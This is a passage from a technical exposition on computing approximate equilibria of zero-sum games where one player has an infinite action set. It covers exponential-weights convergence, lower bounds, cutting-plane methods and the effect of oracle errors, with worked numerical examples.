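| 10 | 0.551 | 0.613 | 0.624 | 0.6180 |
| 100 | 0.553 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.6180 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.551 | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.6182 |

The averaged mixture μ̄ puts 0.551 on a₁ and limits the infinite player to 0.61804, which is 0.00001 above the value. The averaged replies guarantee the infinite player the smaller of 0.6139 and 0.623, which is 0.0042 below the value. The duality gap is 0.0042, about a fourteenth of the guaranteed bound of 0.059. The finite player's recorded regret gives an upper bound of 0.0043 on the gap without another oracle call.

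Nearly all of the gap comes from the infinite player's side. Near the optimum f is flat, so a small error in the probability on a₁ hardly changes what μ̄ guarantees. An error in the average of b changes the infinite player's guarantee by the same amount, and the low early replies (0.500, 0.530, 0.554) stay in that average for the whole run. These replies explain why the gap was still 0.041 after ten rounds. Later rounds add almost nothing to the total shortfall, so the average shortfall falls roughly as 1/t.

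The guarantee is loose here because the η/8 term in the regret bound allows for the actions' payoffs to differ as much as possible in every round. In Game A the two actions soon have nearly equal payoffs, and a round in which all actions have the same payoff adds no regret.

In Game B the costs never become equal. With the same T and η and a first reply of b = 1, the replies alternate between 1 and 0, and the probability on a₁ alternates between 0.500 and 0.441. After 100 rounds the replies average to the even mixture, which is exactly optimal. The finite player's average puts 0.471 on a₁, so the infinite player can get 0.529. The gap is 0.029, half the guaranteed bound.

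The theorem does not bound the gap of any individual round, and the two games also differ in how good the last round is. In Game A, the pair (μ₁₀₀, b₁₀₀) has a gap of less than a millionth, far smaller than that of the averaged pair. In Game B, the last pair has a gap of 0.559, because the finite player can answer the single reply b = 0 with a₁ and incur zero loss.

### A value for every bounded game with one finite side

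The theorem also proves that the game has a value, which the first section took from Wald. Let u be any function with values in [0,1], let the finite player have n actions, and let B be any non-empty set. For every μ and every δ > 0 there is some b within δ of the supremum, by the definition of a supremum. An oracle therefore exists as a mathematical object, whether or not anybody could program it. Run the algorithm with such an oracle and δ = 1/T. The strategies it produces satisfy

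min_μ sup_b u(μ,b) ≤ sup_b u(μ̄,b) ≤ minᵢ u(aᵢ,ξ̄) + √(ln n/(2T)) + 1/T ≤ sup_ξ minᵢ u(aᵢ,ξ) + √(ln n/(2T)) + 1/T.

In the two ends of the inequality, only the error terms depend on T, and they vanish as T grows. So the lowest payoff to which the finite player can hold its opponent is at most the payoff the infinite player can guarantee. The opposite inequality holds in every game because moving second cannot hurt, so the two values are equal. Payoffs in any other bounded range reduce to this case by shifting and rescaling.

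Like Wald's theorem, the argument needs no continuity or compactness, and it needs only finitely supported strategies ξ because ξ̄ uses at most T actions. For finite tables the same reasoning gives von Neumann's theorem, and Freund and Schapire presented it in 1996 as a simple proof.

Compactness gives a shorter proof, if we take von Neumann's theorem for granted. Let m be the supremum of what the infinite player can secure, and suppose it is finite. For any finite subset F of B, the game restricted to F has a value of at most m, so some μ satisfies u(μ,b) ≤ m for every b in F. The set of such μ is closed, and any finite number of these sets have a point in common, because some μ works for the union of their F's. Since the probability vectors form a compact set, all of these sets share a point μ, which holds the infinite player to at most m on the whole of B. This proof does not need bounded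 payoffs, but it gives no procedure for finding μ and no rate. The learning proof gives both, and uses boundedness to get the rate.

Both proofs require one player to have a finite list of strategies. Consider the game where the larger whole number wins. If the finite player can name only 1 to n, the infinite player always wins by naming n + 1, so the value is 1 for every n. If the players swap lists, the value is 0. If both can name any whole number, every mixed strategy of either player loses with probability arbitrarily close to 1 to a large enough number, so the game has no value. The learning proof fails here because ln n becomes infinite, and the compactness proof fails because the set of mixtures over all whole numbers is not compact.

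### Replies to the running average

The theorem above assumes that the oracle responds to the current mixture μₜ. In Lemma C.1 of the 2023 preprint by Assos and colleagues, the reply bₜ is instead within ε of the best against the uniform mixture of μ₁, …, μₜ. Their Algorithm 5 calls the oracle at μₜ alone, yet they derive its guarantee directly from the lemma. The guarantee does not follow from the lemma as written, because the lemma assumes different replies from the ones the algorithm uses. The theorem does cover replies to μₜ, so Algorithm 5 has the guarantee they state once the misprint in its update rule is corrected.

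When the oracle is exact, the lemma is true as well, by an argument called "be the leader". Write Sₜ(b) = u(μ₁,b) + … + u(μₜ,b). An exact reply to the running average maximises Sₜ. The payoff in round t is Sₜ(bₜ) − Sₜ₋₁(bₜ), and Sₜ₋₁(bₜ) is at most the maximum of Sₜ₋₁, so

u(μₜ,bₜ) ≥ max_b Sₜ(b) − max_b Sₜ₋₁(b).

Over all rounds, the right-hand side sums to max_b S_T(b), the total payoff of the best fixed b. The infinite player therefore has no positive regret, and averaged play has a gap of at most √(ln n/(2T)).

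The argument weakens quickly when the replies are approximate. A reply within δ of the best against the average of t mixtures is only within tδ of the best against their sum. The error is therefore up to tδ in round t and δT(T + 1)/2 in total, and the bound on the infinite player's average regret becomes δ(T + 1)/2. With δ = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is 0.505, which is too large to be useful, while replying to the current mixture gives a bound of 0.01.

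The argument works again if the oracle's error on the sum stays fixed, which means its error on the average is δ/t. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (2016) proves a similar lemma, in which an error of ε per call on the cumulative objective adds εT to the total regret. Learners that add a regulariser to the cumulative loss need similarly accurate updates. According to *The Hidden Cost of Approximation in Online Mirror Descent* (2025), updates with error ε add a term of order √ε·T to their total regret, so ε has to be of order 1/T to keep that regret at order √T.

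Game B shows that the lemma's bound itself, a constant times √(ln n/T) + δ, cannot hold in general when δ is positive. Let P be the running average of the probability on a₁. The best payoff against the running average is the larger of P and 1 − P, and b = 1 earns P. An oracle with error δ may therefore keep returning 1 until P drops below 1/2 − δ/2, and then keep returning 0 until P rises above 1/2 + δ/2. Suppose it always switches as late as these limits allow.

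Late in a long run the average P responds slowly, and the stretches between the oracle's switches get longer. Suppose the oracle switches from 1 to 0 in round t, when 1 has come up k more times than 0. By then the finite player has put almost everything on a₂, which has no loss against b = 1. It takes k rounds of zeros to cancel the excess, and during those rounds the probability on a₁ stays near 0 and P keeps falling. The finite player moves to a₁ only after that. The zeros must then continue for about k more rounds to undo the fall in P, and for about 2δt rounds beyond that to carry P up across the band of width δ. When the oracle switches back, roughly 2k rounds after the previous switch, 0 has therefore come up about k + 2δt more times than 1. An excess that grows by 2δt every 2k rounds approaches k = √δ·t.

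So the infinite player's average never becomes even. At each switch one endpoint has about √δ more probability than the other, and between switches P is off by a similar amount. Once T is much larger than 1/δ, the duality gap stays between about (√δ − δ)/2 and (√δ + δ)/2. For δ = 0.01 it never falls below about 0.045, however long the players continue, while the theorem's bound for replies to μₜ falls towards 0.01. For δ = 0.0001 the gap is about 50 times δ, and the ratio grows without limit as δ shrinks, so the lemma fails whatever constant multiplies δ in its bound. Their main theorem on games does not depend on the lemma, because its algorithm calls Algorithm 5, which replies to μₜ.

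### Corrections to the printed algorithm

Anyone who implements Algorithm 5 from the page also has to repair its update. In the preprint, the new weight of the i-th action is the old weight times exp(η u(aₜ₋₁,bᵢ)). The indices are the wrong way round, since i runs over the finite player's actions and t − 1 labels the reply. The sign is wrong too, because in the paper's own convention this player wants u to be small. The factor should be

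exp(−η u(aᵢ,bₜ₋₁)).

The COLT 2023 proceedings version has the same line. Assos and colleagues include the minus sign in the general multiplicative-weights algorithm that Algorithm 5 specialises, which suggests a copying error.

If the indices are corrected but the plus sign is kept, the finite player moves towards whichever action has just given it the higher loss. In Game A, with T = 100 and η = 0.235, the probability on a₁ falls towards 0 and the replies fall with it, so the finite player ends up losing nearly 1 per round by playing a₂. The averaged play has a duality gap of about 0.91, compared with 0.0042 with the correct sign.

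Their definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium has a similar slip in both versions. It requires every deviation to earn at most the current payoff minus ε, where it should be plus ε. No pair of strategies can meet the printed condition for a positive ε, because a player's current payoff is an average of the payoffs from its possible deviations.

The learning rate in Algorithm 5, √(ln n/(2T)), is valid but cautious, at a quarter of the value that minimises the regret bound. It gives a guarantee of about 1.50√(ln n/T) + δ, compared with 0.71√(ln n/T) + δ for the minimising value. For two actions, 100 rounds and an exact oracle, the guarantee is 0.125 instead of 0.059.

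## How many rounds are needed

With an exact oracle, the duality gap after T rounds is at most √(ln n/(2T)). Setting this equal to the target accuracy ε and solving for T gives

T = ln n/(2ε²),

which the user rounds up to a whole number. At this T, the best learning rate √(8 ln n/T) simplifies to 4ε, so it depends on the accuracy but not on the number of actions.

| Finite player's actions n | Rounds for ε = 0.05 | Rounds for ε = 0.01 |
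|---|---|---|
| 10 | 461 | 11,513 |
| 1,000 | 1,382 | 34,539 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,764 | 69,078 |

The number of rounds needed grows much faster with accuracy than with the number of actions. Going from ten actions to a million multiplies the rounds by six, while cutting ε by a factor of five multiplies them by 25.

A game with a low value v needs fewer rounds. The regret bound for such games, √(2v ln n/T) + ln n/T, falls to 0.01 after about 8,200 rounds when v = 0.05 and n = 1,000, compared with 34,539 in the table. To get this reduction, the finite player must know in advance that v is at most 0.05.

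### The cost of a round

Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) state that the method needs on the order of ln n/ε² oracle calls, plus processing time of order n per call to handle the n payoffs and n running totals. For a million actions and ε = 0.01, that means 69,078 calls and about 69 billion payoff evaluations. If each call takes one second, the calls alone take 19 hours.

Because the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of actions, a problem can need few rounds and still be infeasible. With 2¹⁰⁰ actions and ε = 0.05, the formula gives only 13,863 rounds, but no computer can evaluate 2¹⁰⁰ payoffs even once. A finite player with that many actions needs a shortcut, such as a second oracle.

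These counts do not depend on the size of B, and Arora and colleagues remark that the number of columns in the table does not matter. As the previous section showed, an infinite player that replies to μₜ has no regret beyond the oracle error, however many actions it has.

The size or complexity of B can still affect the oracle's running time. If B is a list of m actions and the oracle checks all of them, each call takes about nm multiplications, and the whole method takes about nm ln n/(2ε²). If B is an interval and the best reply has a formula, as in Game A, a call takes almost no time.

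Aradillas Fernández and colleagues point out that finding a near-optimal mixture can take fewer oracle calls than finding the finite player's best single action, which takes n calls, one for each action's worst case. At ε = 0.05, the formula above gives fewer than n calls once n exceeds about 1,460, and it gives 2,764 calls for a million actions. The mixture is also at most ε worse than the best single action.

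### Stopping early

The formula covers the worst game, and many games need far fewer rounds. After t rounds the program already holds a lower bound on the value, the smallest of the n running averages, which is what the infinite player's averaged replies secure. There are two good choices for the upper bound:

- the smallest payoff u(μₛ,bₛ) recorded so far, which requires no further oracle call, because with an exact oracle it equals f(μₛ);
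- f(μ̄), the most that the infinite player can get against the averaged mixture, which requires one more call.

With an inexact oracle, δ must be added to both bounds. If the user relies on the first bound, the finite player's strategy should be the μₛ that achieved it, as in Arora and colleagues' version of the theorem. The program can stop once the upper bound minus the lower bound is at most ε. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues recommend this check and used it on a treatment-choice problem.

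In Game A, the formula gives 139 rounds for ε = 0.05. With η = 0.2, after ten rounds the averaged replies guarantee the infinite player at least 0.571, and the averaged mixture limits that player to at most 0.619. The gap of 0.048 is below ε, so the run can stop at that point.

In Game B the saving is larger. The first mixture is even and limits the infinite player to 0.5. After two rounds the replies are 1 and 0, and their even mixture secures 0.5. The two bounds are equal, so the program has found an exact equilibrium. After a third round, the even mixture of the replies 1, 0 and 1 secures only 1/3. Another round can therefore make the averaged strategy worse, so a program should keep the best strategy found so far for each player. The two strategies can come from different rounds, because each one bounds the same number v.

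These bounds are valid however the program found the strategies, so a user can also try a learning rate that the theory does not recommend. In Game A, η = 1 reaches a gap below 0.05 after two rounds instead of ten. But in Game B, the same rate makes the probability on a₁ swing between 0.5 and 0.269, and the gap of the averaged play never falls below 0.115. The rate 4ε is slower on easy games but always reaches the target within T rounds.

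### Regret bounds do not settle the matter

A well-known lower bound concerns regret, so it does not by itself rule out another method that solves every game in far fewer rounds. Arora and colleagues prove the bound with random losses. One action always has a loss of 1/2, and every other action has a loss of 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin flip in each round. Nobody can predict the flips, so every rule has an average loss of 1/2 per round. After T rounds, however, the best of the n − 1 random actions has a total loss below T/2 by an amount of order √(T ln n). Every rule therefore has an average regret of at least order √(ln n/T) against some sequence of losses.

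Solving a game is easier than minimizing regret in two respects. The payoffs come from best replies in one fixed game, whereas the regret lower bound allows any sequence of payoffs. A method for solving games also only has to produce a good pair of strategies at the end, so it can play badly along the way and do something cleverer with the oracle's replies than average them. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues warn that regret bounds do not show whether another algorithm could find an ε-minimax strategy in fewer steps. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) makes the same distinction for algorithms that query an unknown table, since only their final output has to be an approximate equilibrium.

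A bound that does apply comes from optimisation. Suppose an algorithm minimises a convex function f over the probability vectors and chooses each point from the values and subgradients of f that it has already seen. Suppose also that f changes by at most M times the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. Ben-Tal, Margalit and Nemirovski (2001), in *The Ordered Subsets Mirror Descent Optimization Method with Applications to Tomography*, a paper about reconstructing medical images, showed that every deterministic algorithm of this kind needs a number of steps of at least the order of

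min(M²/ε², n)

on some such function.

This result carries over to games with an infinite player. At each point, f has a tangent plane that lies below it. On the set of probability vectors, a plane is a linear function of μ, so a list of n payoffs can represent it. If B is the set of all these planes, the infinite player's best reply to μ is a plane that touches f at μ, and the value of the game is the minimum of f. The payoffs lie in a range whose width is a fixed multiple of M. Every convex function that Ben-Tal and colleagues consider therefore defines a game with a best-response oracle.

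For payoffs in [0,1], M is 1. With a million actions and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is of order 10,000 calls, and exponential weights uses 69,078. Apart from constants, they differ by a factor of ln n. With ten actions and the same ε, the lower bound is of order ten calls, while exponential weights uses 11,513, so a much better method may exist when n is small.

### How many actions a good mixture needs

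Another lower bound comes from the number of actions the infinite player must mix. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to n, and the infinite player wins 0 if the numbers match and 1 otherwise. The uniform mixture guarantees 1 − 1/n, which is the value of the game. A mixture of k numbers guarantees at most 1 − 1/k, because the finite player can pick the most likely one. To get within ε of the value, the infinite player must therefore mix at least 1/(ε + 1/n) numbers, which is nearly 20 when ε = 0.05 and n is large. Each oracle call returns one action, so a method that builds its mixture from the oracle's replies needs at least that many calls.

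The number of actions a mixture needs can be bounded independently of ε. A mixture ξ affects the finite player only through its n average payoffs, which form a point in n-dimensional space. This point is an average of the payoff vectors of single actions, so by Carathéodory's theorem n + 1 of these vectors are enough to produce it. Only n actions are needed to secure at least as much as ξ does, because one can raise all n payoffs equally until the point reaches the boundary of the set of possible averages, and any boundary point is an average of at most n payoff vectors.

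The other bound is useful even when n is large. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, showed that each player has a near-optimal strategy that picks uniformly from a short list. To prove this for the infinite player, we draw k actions independently from an optimal mixture. Against any fixed action aᵢ, the average payoff of the k draws has expected value at least v, and by Hoeffding's inequality it falls short of v by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2kε²). When k exceeds ln n/(2ε²), this probability is below 1/n, so the expected number of finite-player actions that hold the list below v − ε is less than one. Some list therefore has no such action. If no optimal mixture exists, the same argument works with one that is optimal up to an arbitrarily small margin.

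Althöfer found the result independently in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations* (1994). His theorem is broader because it applies to any mixture, not only optimal ones. For any given mixture, some probability vector with on the order of ln n/ε² non-zero entries reproduces all n average payoffs to within ε, according to a review of *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996).

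The length of the list equals the round count, ln n/(2ε²), because both proofs use Hoeffding's lemma. Klein and Young write in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* that replacing the random draws in the Lipton–Young proof with deterministic choices gives an algorithm whose number of best-response oracle calls is of the same order.

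Either bound can be the smaller one, depending on n and ε. When the finite player has a million actions and ε = 0.05, the infinite player needs at most 2,764 actions by the sampling argument and at most a million by Carathéodory's. With ten actions and ε = 0.01, the bounds are 11,513 and ten. In the second case, a user can reduce the number of actions in the output by solving the linear program restricted to the recorded replies. An optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region gives positive probability to at most n actions and guarantees at least as much as the averaged replies.

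Klein and Young proved that lists of logarithmic length cannot be made much shorter in general. Their hard game is a random table in which each entry is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the value is close to p. If the infinite player uses only a few columns, some rows will by chance contain unusually few ones in those columns, because the table has many more rows than the number of columns used. The finite player can mix over these rows and push the payoff well below p. For any given small set of columns, the probability that this strategy fails is so small that, with high probability, it works against every small set.

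The bound on the list also gives a bound on oracle calls. Suppose an algorithm outputs an action that the oracle never returned. If we delete from B every action the oracle did not return, all its earlier replies are still best replies, so the algorithm runs exactly as before and outputs an action that no longer exists. An algorithm that is always correct must therefore build the infinite player's mixture from actions the oracle has returned, which takes at least one call for each action in the mixture.

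Klein and Young measure error relative to the value. In absolute terms, their result says that the number of calls is at least of the order of the smallest of

v ln n/ε², n^(1/2 − γ) and |B|,

for any fixed γ between 0 and 1/2, as long as ε is at most a tenth of v. The first term has the same form as the leading term 2v ln n/ε² in the round count for games of low value, so exponential weights has the right dependence on v, n and ε together. The bound covers deterministic algorithms and also randomised ones that never err.

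In practice, this result describes how the number of rounds grows but gives little guidance for any particular run. At v = 1/2, the constant in the theorem is more than 2,000 times smaller than the one in the round count, and at ε = 0.05 the first term is the smallest only when n exceeds about ten million. The result also concerns the infinite player's mixture, so a user who wants only a good μ is instead bound by the result of Ben-Tal and colleagues, which lacks the factor ln n.

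### Cutting planes when n is small

When the finite player has few actions, methods that use the oracle as a separation test can need far fewer calls. If the oracle returns b at μ, then any mixture μ′ with u(μ′,b) > u(μ,b) is worse than μ, because the infinite player can still play b against it. The method can therefore discard all such μ′.

The simplest version always queries the centre of gravity of the remaining region. A cut through this point leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the volume. To see when the method can stop, let μ* be an optimal mixture and consider all the mixtures (1 − ε)μ* + εμ′, where μ′ is any probability vector. They fill a fraction ε^(n−1) of the original volume, and each holds the infinite player to at most v + ε. Once the remaining volume is smaller than that, the method must have discarded one of them, and the μ it queried in that round was at least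 as good. The number of calls is therefore about

2.18 (n − 1) ln(1/ε).

The centre of gravity is very hard to compute in many dimensions. The ellipsoid method instead encloses the remaining region in an ellipsoid and queries the ellipsoid's centre. After each cut, it replaces the ellipsoid with a smaller one. If one of the centre's probabilities is negative, the method cuts along the constraint that this probability be nonnegative, without calling the oracle. Each step shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2n)), and the same stopping argument gives at most 2n(n − 1) ln((n − 1)/ε) calls.

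| Calls for ε = 0.01 | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 11,513 | 34,539 | 69,078 |
| Centre of gravity | 91 | about 10,000 | about 10 million |
| Ellipsoid method, at most | 1,225 | 23 million | 3.7 × 10¹³ |

The number of calls in both cutting methods depends on ε only through its logarithm. With ten actions, going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.0001 doubles the calls of the centre-of-gravity method and multiplies those of exponential weights by 10,000. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which grow as 1/ε² only until they reach n or a power of n. The centre-of-gravity method's number of calls exceeds n by only a logarithmic factor.

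These methods directly produce only the finite player's mixture. The infinite player's mixture comes from the linear program over the recorded replies, which are enough by the deletion argument. If B contained only these replies, the method would have made the same queries and received the same answers, so its guarantee also holds for this smaller game. The smaller game's value is therefore at least v − ε, and an optimal strategy for the infinite player in it guarantees at least v − ε in the full game. Hartline, Johnsen and Shah (2024), in *Subgame Optimal and Prior-Independent Online Algorithms*, name online learning and the ellipsoid method as the two efficient ways to find equilibria when one player has a very large action space.

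A user can also solve that linear program after every call and use its optimal μ as the next query. Dantzig and Wolfe's decomposition method, from around 1960, follows this idea but has no comparable bound on the number of calls. According to Klein and Young, finding queries that converged reasonably fast was an art before guaranteed rates appeared around 1990.

### Faster methods for explicit tables

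If both players have finitely many actions and the program can work with the whole payoff table, much faster methods exist. Researchers compare them by the number of queries they make, where each query uses matrix-vector products to turn a mixture for each player into the expected payoff of every action of both players. Multiplicative weights needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, ignoring logarithms. In 2004 Nemirovski's mirror prox method reduced this to 1/ε, and Nesterov reached the same rate by smoothing.

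The ε^(−1) rate stood for about twenty years, until Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026) reduced it to ε^(−8/9) in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (2026) then lowered it to ε^(−2/3). A lower bound of Kornowski and Shamir shows that this is the best possible rate for deterministic algorithms, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates ε^(−2), ε^(−1), ε^(−8/9) and ε^(−2/3) correspond to about 10,000, 100, 60 and 22 queries.

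The last two improvements again depend on the difference between minimizing regret and solving a game. Karmarkar and colleagues note that if the two players learn only from the payoffs they have observed, their regret cannot in general shrink faster than 1/T. A method that finds equilibria through low regret therefore needs at least on the order of 1/ε rounds. The newer algorithms need fewer because they can query pairs of strategies that no low-regret player would choose.

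None of these methods works with a best-response oracle alone. A matrix-vector query returns the payoff of every b in B against μ, and for an infinite B that is an infinite list, of which the oracle supplies one entry. Nesterov's smoothing shows the difficulty clearly. It replaces the maximum over m columns with the smooth function

(1/β) ln Σ_b exp(β u(μ,b)),

which exceeds the maximum by at most ln m/β. The sum needs every column's payoff, and when m is infinite the bound on the error is infinite as well.

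Optimistic Hedge looks easier to transfer, because it changes only the finite player's update. It counts the latest payoffs twice when computing the next probabilities, in effect guessing that the next round will resemble the last one. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, bounds each player's total regret by three terms. For the finite player, and any c between 0 and 1, they are

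ln n/η + (η/2c) × (sum of squared changes in the payoffs) − ((1 − c)/2η) × (sum of squared changes in its own probabilities).

If both players use the rule, each player's payoffs change by no more than the other player's probabilities do. With small enough learning rates, the negative term in each bound cancels the positive term in the other. The two total regrets then sum to a constant of order ln n + ln m, so the duality gap falls as 1/T.

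This cancellation fails when the infinite player best-responds. That player has no regret, but its regret bound contains no negative term, and it can move all its probability from one action to another in a single round. In Game B the replies jump between 0 and 1, so the payoff of each action changes by 1 every round, however little the finite player moves. In this game, optimistic Hedge with η = 0.2 has an average regret of 0.074, three times that of the ordinary rule. The duality gap of the averaged play is about 0.025 with either rule and, for a fixed η, does not shrink with more rounds. In Game A the best reply moves gradually with μ, and even the ordinary rule's gap falls roughly as 1/t.

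The lower bounds show that no other adjustment can achieve the faster rates in general. When n is at least 1/ε², the bound of Ben-Tal and colleagues requires on the order of 1/ε² oracle calls. Kornowski and Shamir's *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (2024) finds a similar divide for explicit tables, where any improvement on 1/ε² requires multiplying the table by vectors from both sides.

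A stronger oracle does help. Klein and Young explain that their lower bound does not apply to the 1/ε methods because these solve a harder subproblem in each round, with a nonlinear objective or extra constraints. In Bienstock and Iyengar's method, each step is a quadratic program with a cap on every variable. In a game, such a cap forces the infinite player to spread its reply over several actions, which prevents the jumps seen in Game B. The ellipsoid method can solve a quadratic program using only ordinary best replies, but Klein and Young note that the number of calls, though polynomial, is quite large.

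## What oracle errors do to the result

The duality gap is the sum of the two players' regrets. The finite player's regret bound holds against any replies, so a weak oracle can widen the gap only through the infinite player's regret. Errors in the n payoffs that the finite player uses for its update instead raise the finite player's regret.

### Errors that vary from round to round

Let δₜ = sup_b u(μₜ,b) − u(μₜ,bₜ) be the shortfall of the reply in round t. The proof for averaged play uses the oracle's accuracy once per round, so δₜ can take the place of δ there, and the result is

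gap(μ̄,ξ̄) ≤ √(ln n/(2T)) + (δ₁ + … + δ_T)/T.

More rounds shrink the first term but do not change the second. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a fixed δ. The number of rounds that gives accuracy ε with an exact oracle gives accuracy ε + δ with an approximate one.

Oracle errors can hurt either player. If the payoff depends only on b, all of the finite player's strategies are equally good, and an oracle that always returns an action δ below the best reduces the infinite player's payoff by exactly δ. The finite player can be hurt in a game where it has 100 actions and the infinite player has two. Against b₂, the finite player loses 0.4 whatever it plays. Against b₁, it loses 0.5 with any of its first 99 actions and 0.4 with a₁₀₀. The value is 0.4, since the finite player can always choose a₁₀₀. At the uniform starting mixture, b₁ earns 0.499 and b₂ earns 0.4,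 so an oracle with δ = 0.1 may return b₂. All 100 payoffs are then equal, so the weights do not change and the oracle may return b₂ forever. The finite player then ends with the uniform mixture, which loses 0.499 against b₁.

Since only the average error matters, early oracle calls can be less accurate than later ones. If the error δₜ of call t is at most c/√t, the average error over T calls is at most 2c/√T, which shrinks at the same rate as the average regret. With c = 0.5 and T = 10,000, the first call may be off by 0.5 and the last by 0.005, and the average error is at most 0.01.

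The bound also shows how to balance the number of oracle calls against their accuracy. Suppose a call with error δ takes time proportional to 1/δᵏ, as a grid search in k dimensions does when payoffs change at a bounded rate. Reducing the regret term to r takes a number of calls proportional to 1/r², so the total time is proportional to 1/(r²δᵏ). For a target gap g = r + δ, the total time is smallest when r = 2g/(k + 2) and δ = kg/(k + 2). Oracle error should therefore make up a third of the gap in one dimension and five sixths in ten dimensions.

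### Failures and random errors

Sometimes a search crashes, runs out of time or stops at a useless point. Payoffs lie in [0,1], so the shortfall of any reply is at most 1. If the oracle fails in a fraction φ of the rounds and has error δ in the others, the average error is at most δ + φ. A search that fails in 2% of rounds adds at most 0.02 to the gap, no matter which rounds fail.

Random oracle failures are easy to make less likely. A program can compute u(μ,b) from the n payoffs of a reply b, so it can call the oracle several times at the same μ and keep the best reply. If each call fails independently with probability 0.3, all five of five calls fail with probability about 0.0024.

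A randomised oracle's guarantee may hold only on average. *Online Agnostic Boosting via Regret Minimization* (2020) solves zero-sum games with an oracle whose expected payoff is within a fixed error of the best. This oracle may also return a strategy from outside the set against which its performance is measured. If the expected shortfall in each round, given the earlier rounds, is at most δ, then the expected gap is at most √(ln n/(2T)) + δ. In a single run, the average shortfall exceeds δ + √(ln(1/q)/(2T)) with probability at most q, by Azuma's extension of Hoeffding's inequality to dependent rounds. For T = 10,000 and q = 0.01, the extra term added to δ is 0.015.

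### Oracles that secure a share of the best payoff

For many hard search problems the known guarantees are ratios. The oracle's reply then satisfies

u(μ,b) ≥ α sup_b′ u(μ,b′)

for some α between 0 and 1. Write R for the finite player's regret bound √(ln n/(2T)) and f(μ) for sup_b u(μ,b), as before. The average payoff over the run is at least α times the average of f(μₜ), and since f is convex, that average is at least f(μ̄). The finite player's regret bound then gives

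minᵢ u(aᵢ,ξ̄) ≥ αf(μ̄) − R.

Because f(μ̄) is at least v, the infinite player is guaranteed at least αv − R. Because the left-hand side is at most v, the finite player can hold the infinite player to at most (v + R)/α.

With α = 1/2, v = 0.4 and a negligible R, the infinite player secures at least 0.2 and the finite player loses at most 0.8. The same inequality shows that one run cannot reach both bounds. If the infinite player secures only 0.2, then f(μ̄) is at most 0.4, so the finite player's strategy is optimal. If f(μ̄) is 0.8, the infinite player secures the full 0.4. The finite player can come close to the 0.8 bound in a modified version of the 100-action game. If the loss from each of the first 99 actions against b₁ is raised from 0.5 to 0.8, an oracle with α = 1/2 may still return b₂ in every round. The uniform mixture can then lose 0.796, although the game's value is 0.4.

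Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, built a general reduction on this argument. Their user has m objective functions and wants a solution that does well on the worst of them. The adversary who picks the objective is the finite player, and the user, whose set of solutions may be enormous, is the infinite player. The oracle solves an easier problem, which is to find a good solution when the probabilities of the objectives are known. Chen and colleagues mostly count losses, so their user minimises, the adversary maximises, and α is at least 1. They prove that the uniform distribution over the oracle's solutions has a worst-case expected loss of at most

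ατ + √(2 ln m/T),

where τ is the lowest worst-case loss of any single solution. Their proof also works with the value of the game in place of τ. This is a stronger result, because randomising can only lower the worst-case loss. Their learning rate, √(ln m/(2T)), is a quarter of the one used here, and the larger rate halves the second term.

In one of their applications the user wants high rewards, as the infinite player does here. The user picks a set of k items, and each objective is a submodular function, meaning that an item adds no more to a set than to any subset of it. Finding the best set is NP-hard even for one such function. If adding an item never lowers the reward, a greedy procedure, which keeps adding the item with the largest immediate gain, reaches at least 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 of the best reward. A weighted average of such functions has the same two properties, so the ratio holds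 against every mixture μ, as the oracle requires, and not only for single objectives. The user therefore secures about 63.2% of τ, minus the regret.

Chen and colleagues also give a version with faster convergence, in which the user secures at least

α(1 − η)τ − ln m/(ηT).

For 50 objectives and η = 0.05, the last term reaches 0.01 after 7,825 rounds, whereas √(ln m/(2T)) takes 19,561. In exchange, the guarantee falls by 5% of ατ, which may be acceptable to a user who already loses a third of the reward by using the greedy procedure.

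A ratio oracle is much less useful to a player who moves first. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* explains that a learner with vanishing regret could solve the underlying search problem to within a small additive error, which may be impossible when only a ratio is attainable. Learners with a ratio oracle therefore compete with a fixed fraction of the best action's payoff. According to *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* (2018), an early method of this kind needed a number of oracle calls per round proportional to the number of rounds. The 2018 algorithms reduced this to a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The infinite player avoids the problem because it knows μₜ when it replies, and it needs only one call per round.

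### Errors in the recorded payoffs

If the finite player updates its weights with estimates of the payoffs u(aᵢ,bₜ), the regret bound applies to the regret computed from those estimates. We still need to determine how much the true regret differs.

If every estimate is within κ of the truth, the true regret exceeds the regret computed from the estimates by at most 2κ, because the finite player's own loss and the loss of its best single action can each be off by κ. An error that adds the same amount to all n payoffs cancels, but an error that always favours one action does not. For example, if the loss is always 0.50 for a₁ and 0.52 for a₂, but the program records 0.49 for a₂, the finite player moves to a₂ and its loss is 0.02 higher than necessary in every round.

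Random noise does less harm than bias if it is fresh in every round. Let each estimate lie in [0,1] and have the correct mean, given everything that happened earlier. The finite player has fixed μₜ before the program draws the noise, so the estimated loss of μₜ also has the correct mean. Compared with an optimal mixture μ*, the noise cancels on average, and with an exact oracle the expected value of f(μ̄) is still at most v + R. In a single run, Azuma's inequality adds

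√(2 ln(1/q)/T)

to this bound, except with probability q. The infinite player's guarantee concerns the cheapest of the n actions, and some action may have been lucky in its noise, so the extra term there is √(2 ln(n/q)/T). For a thousand actions, 34,539 rounds and q = 0.05, the finite player's mixture is within 0.023 of optimal and the duality gap is at most 0.034. Exact payoffs would give 0.01 for both.

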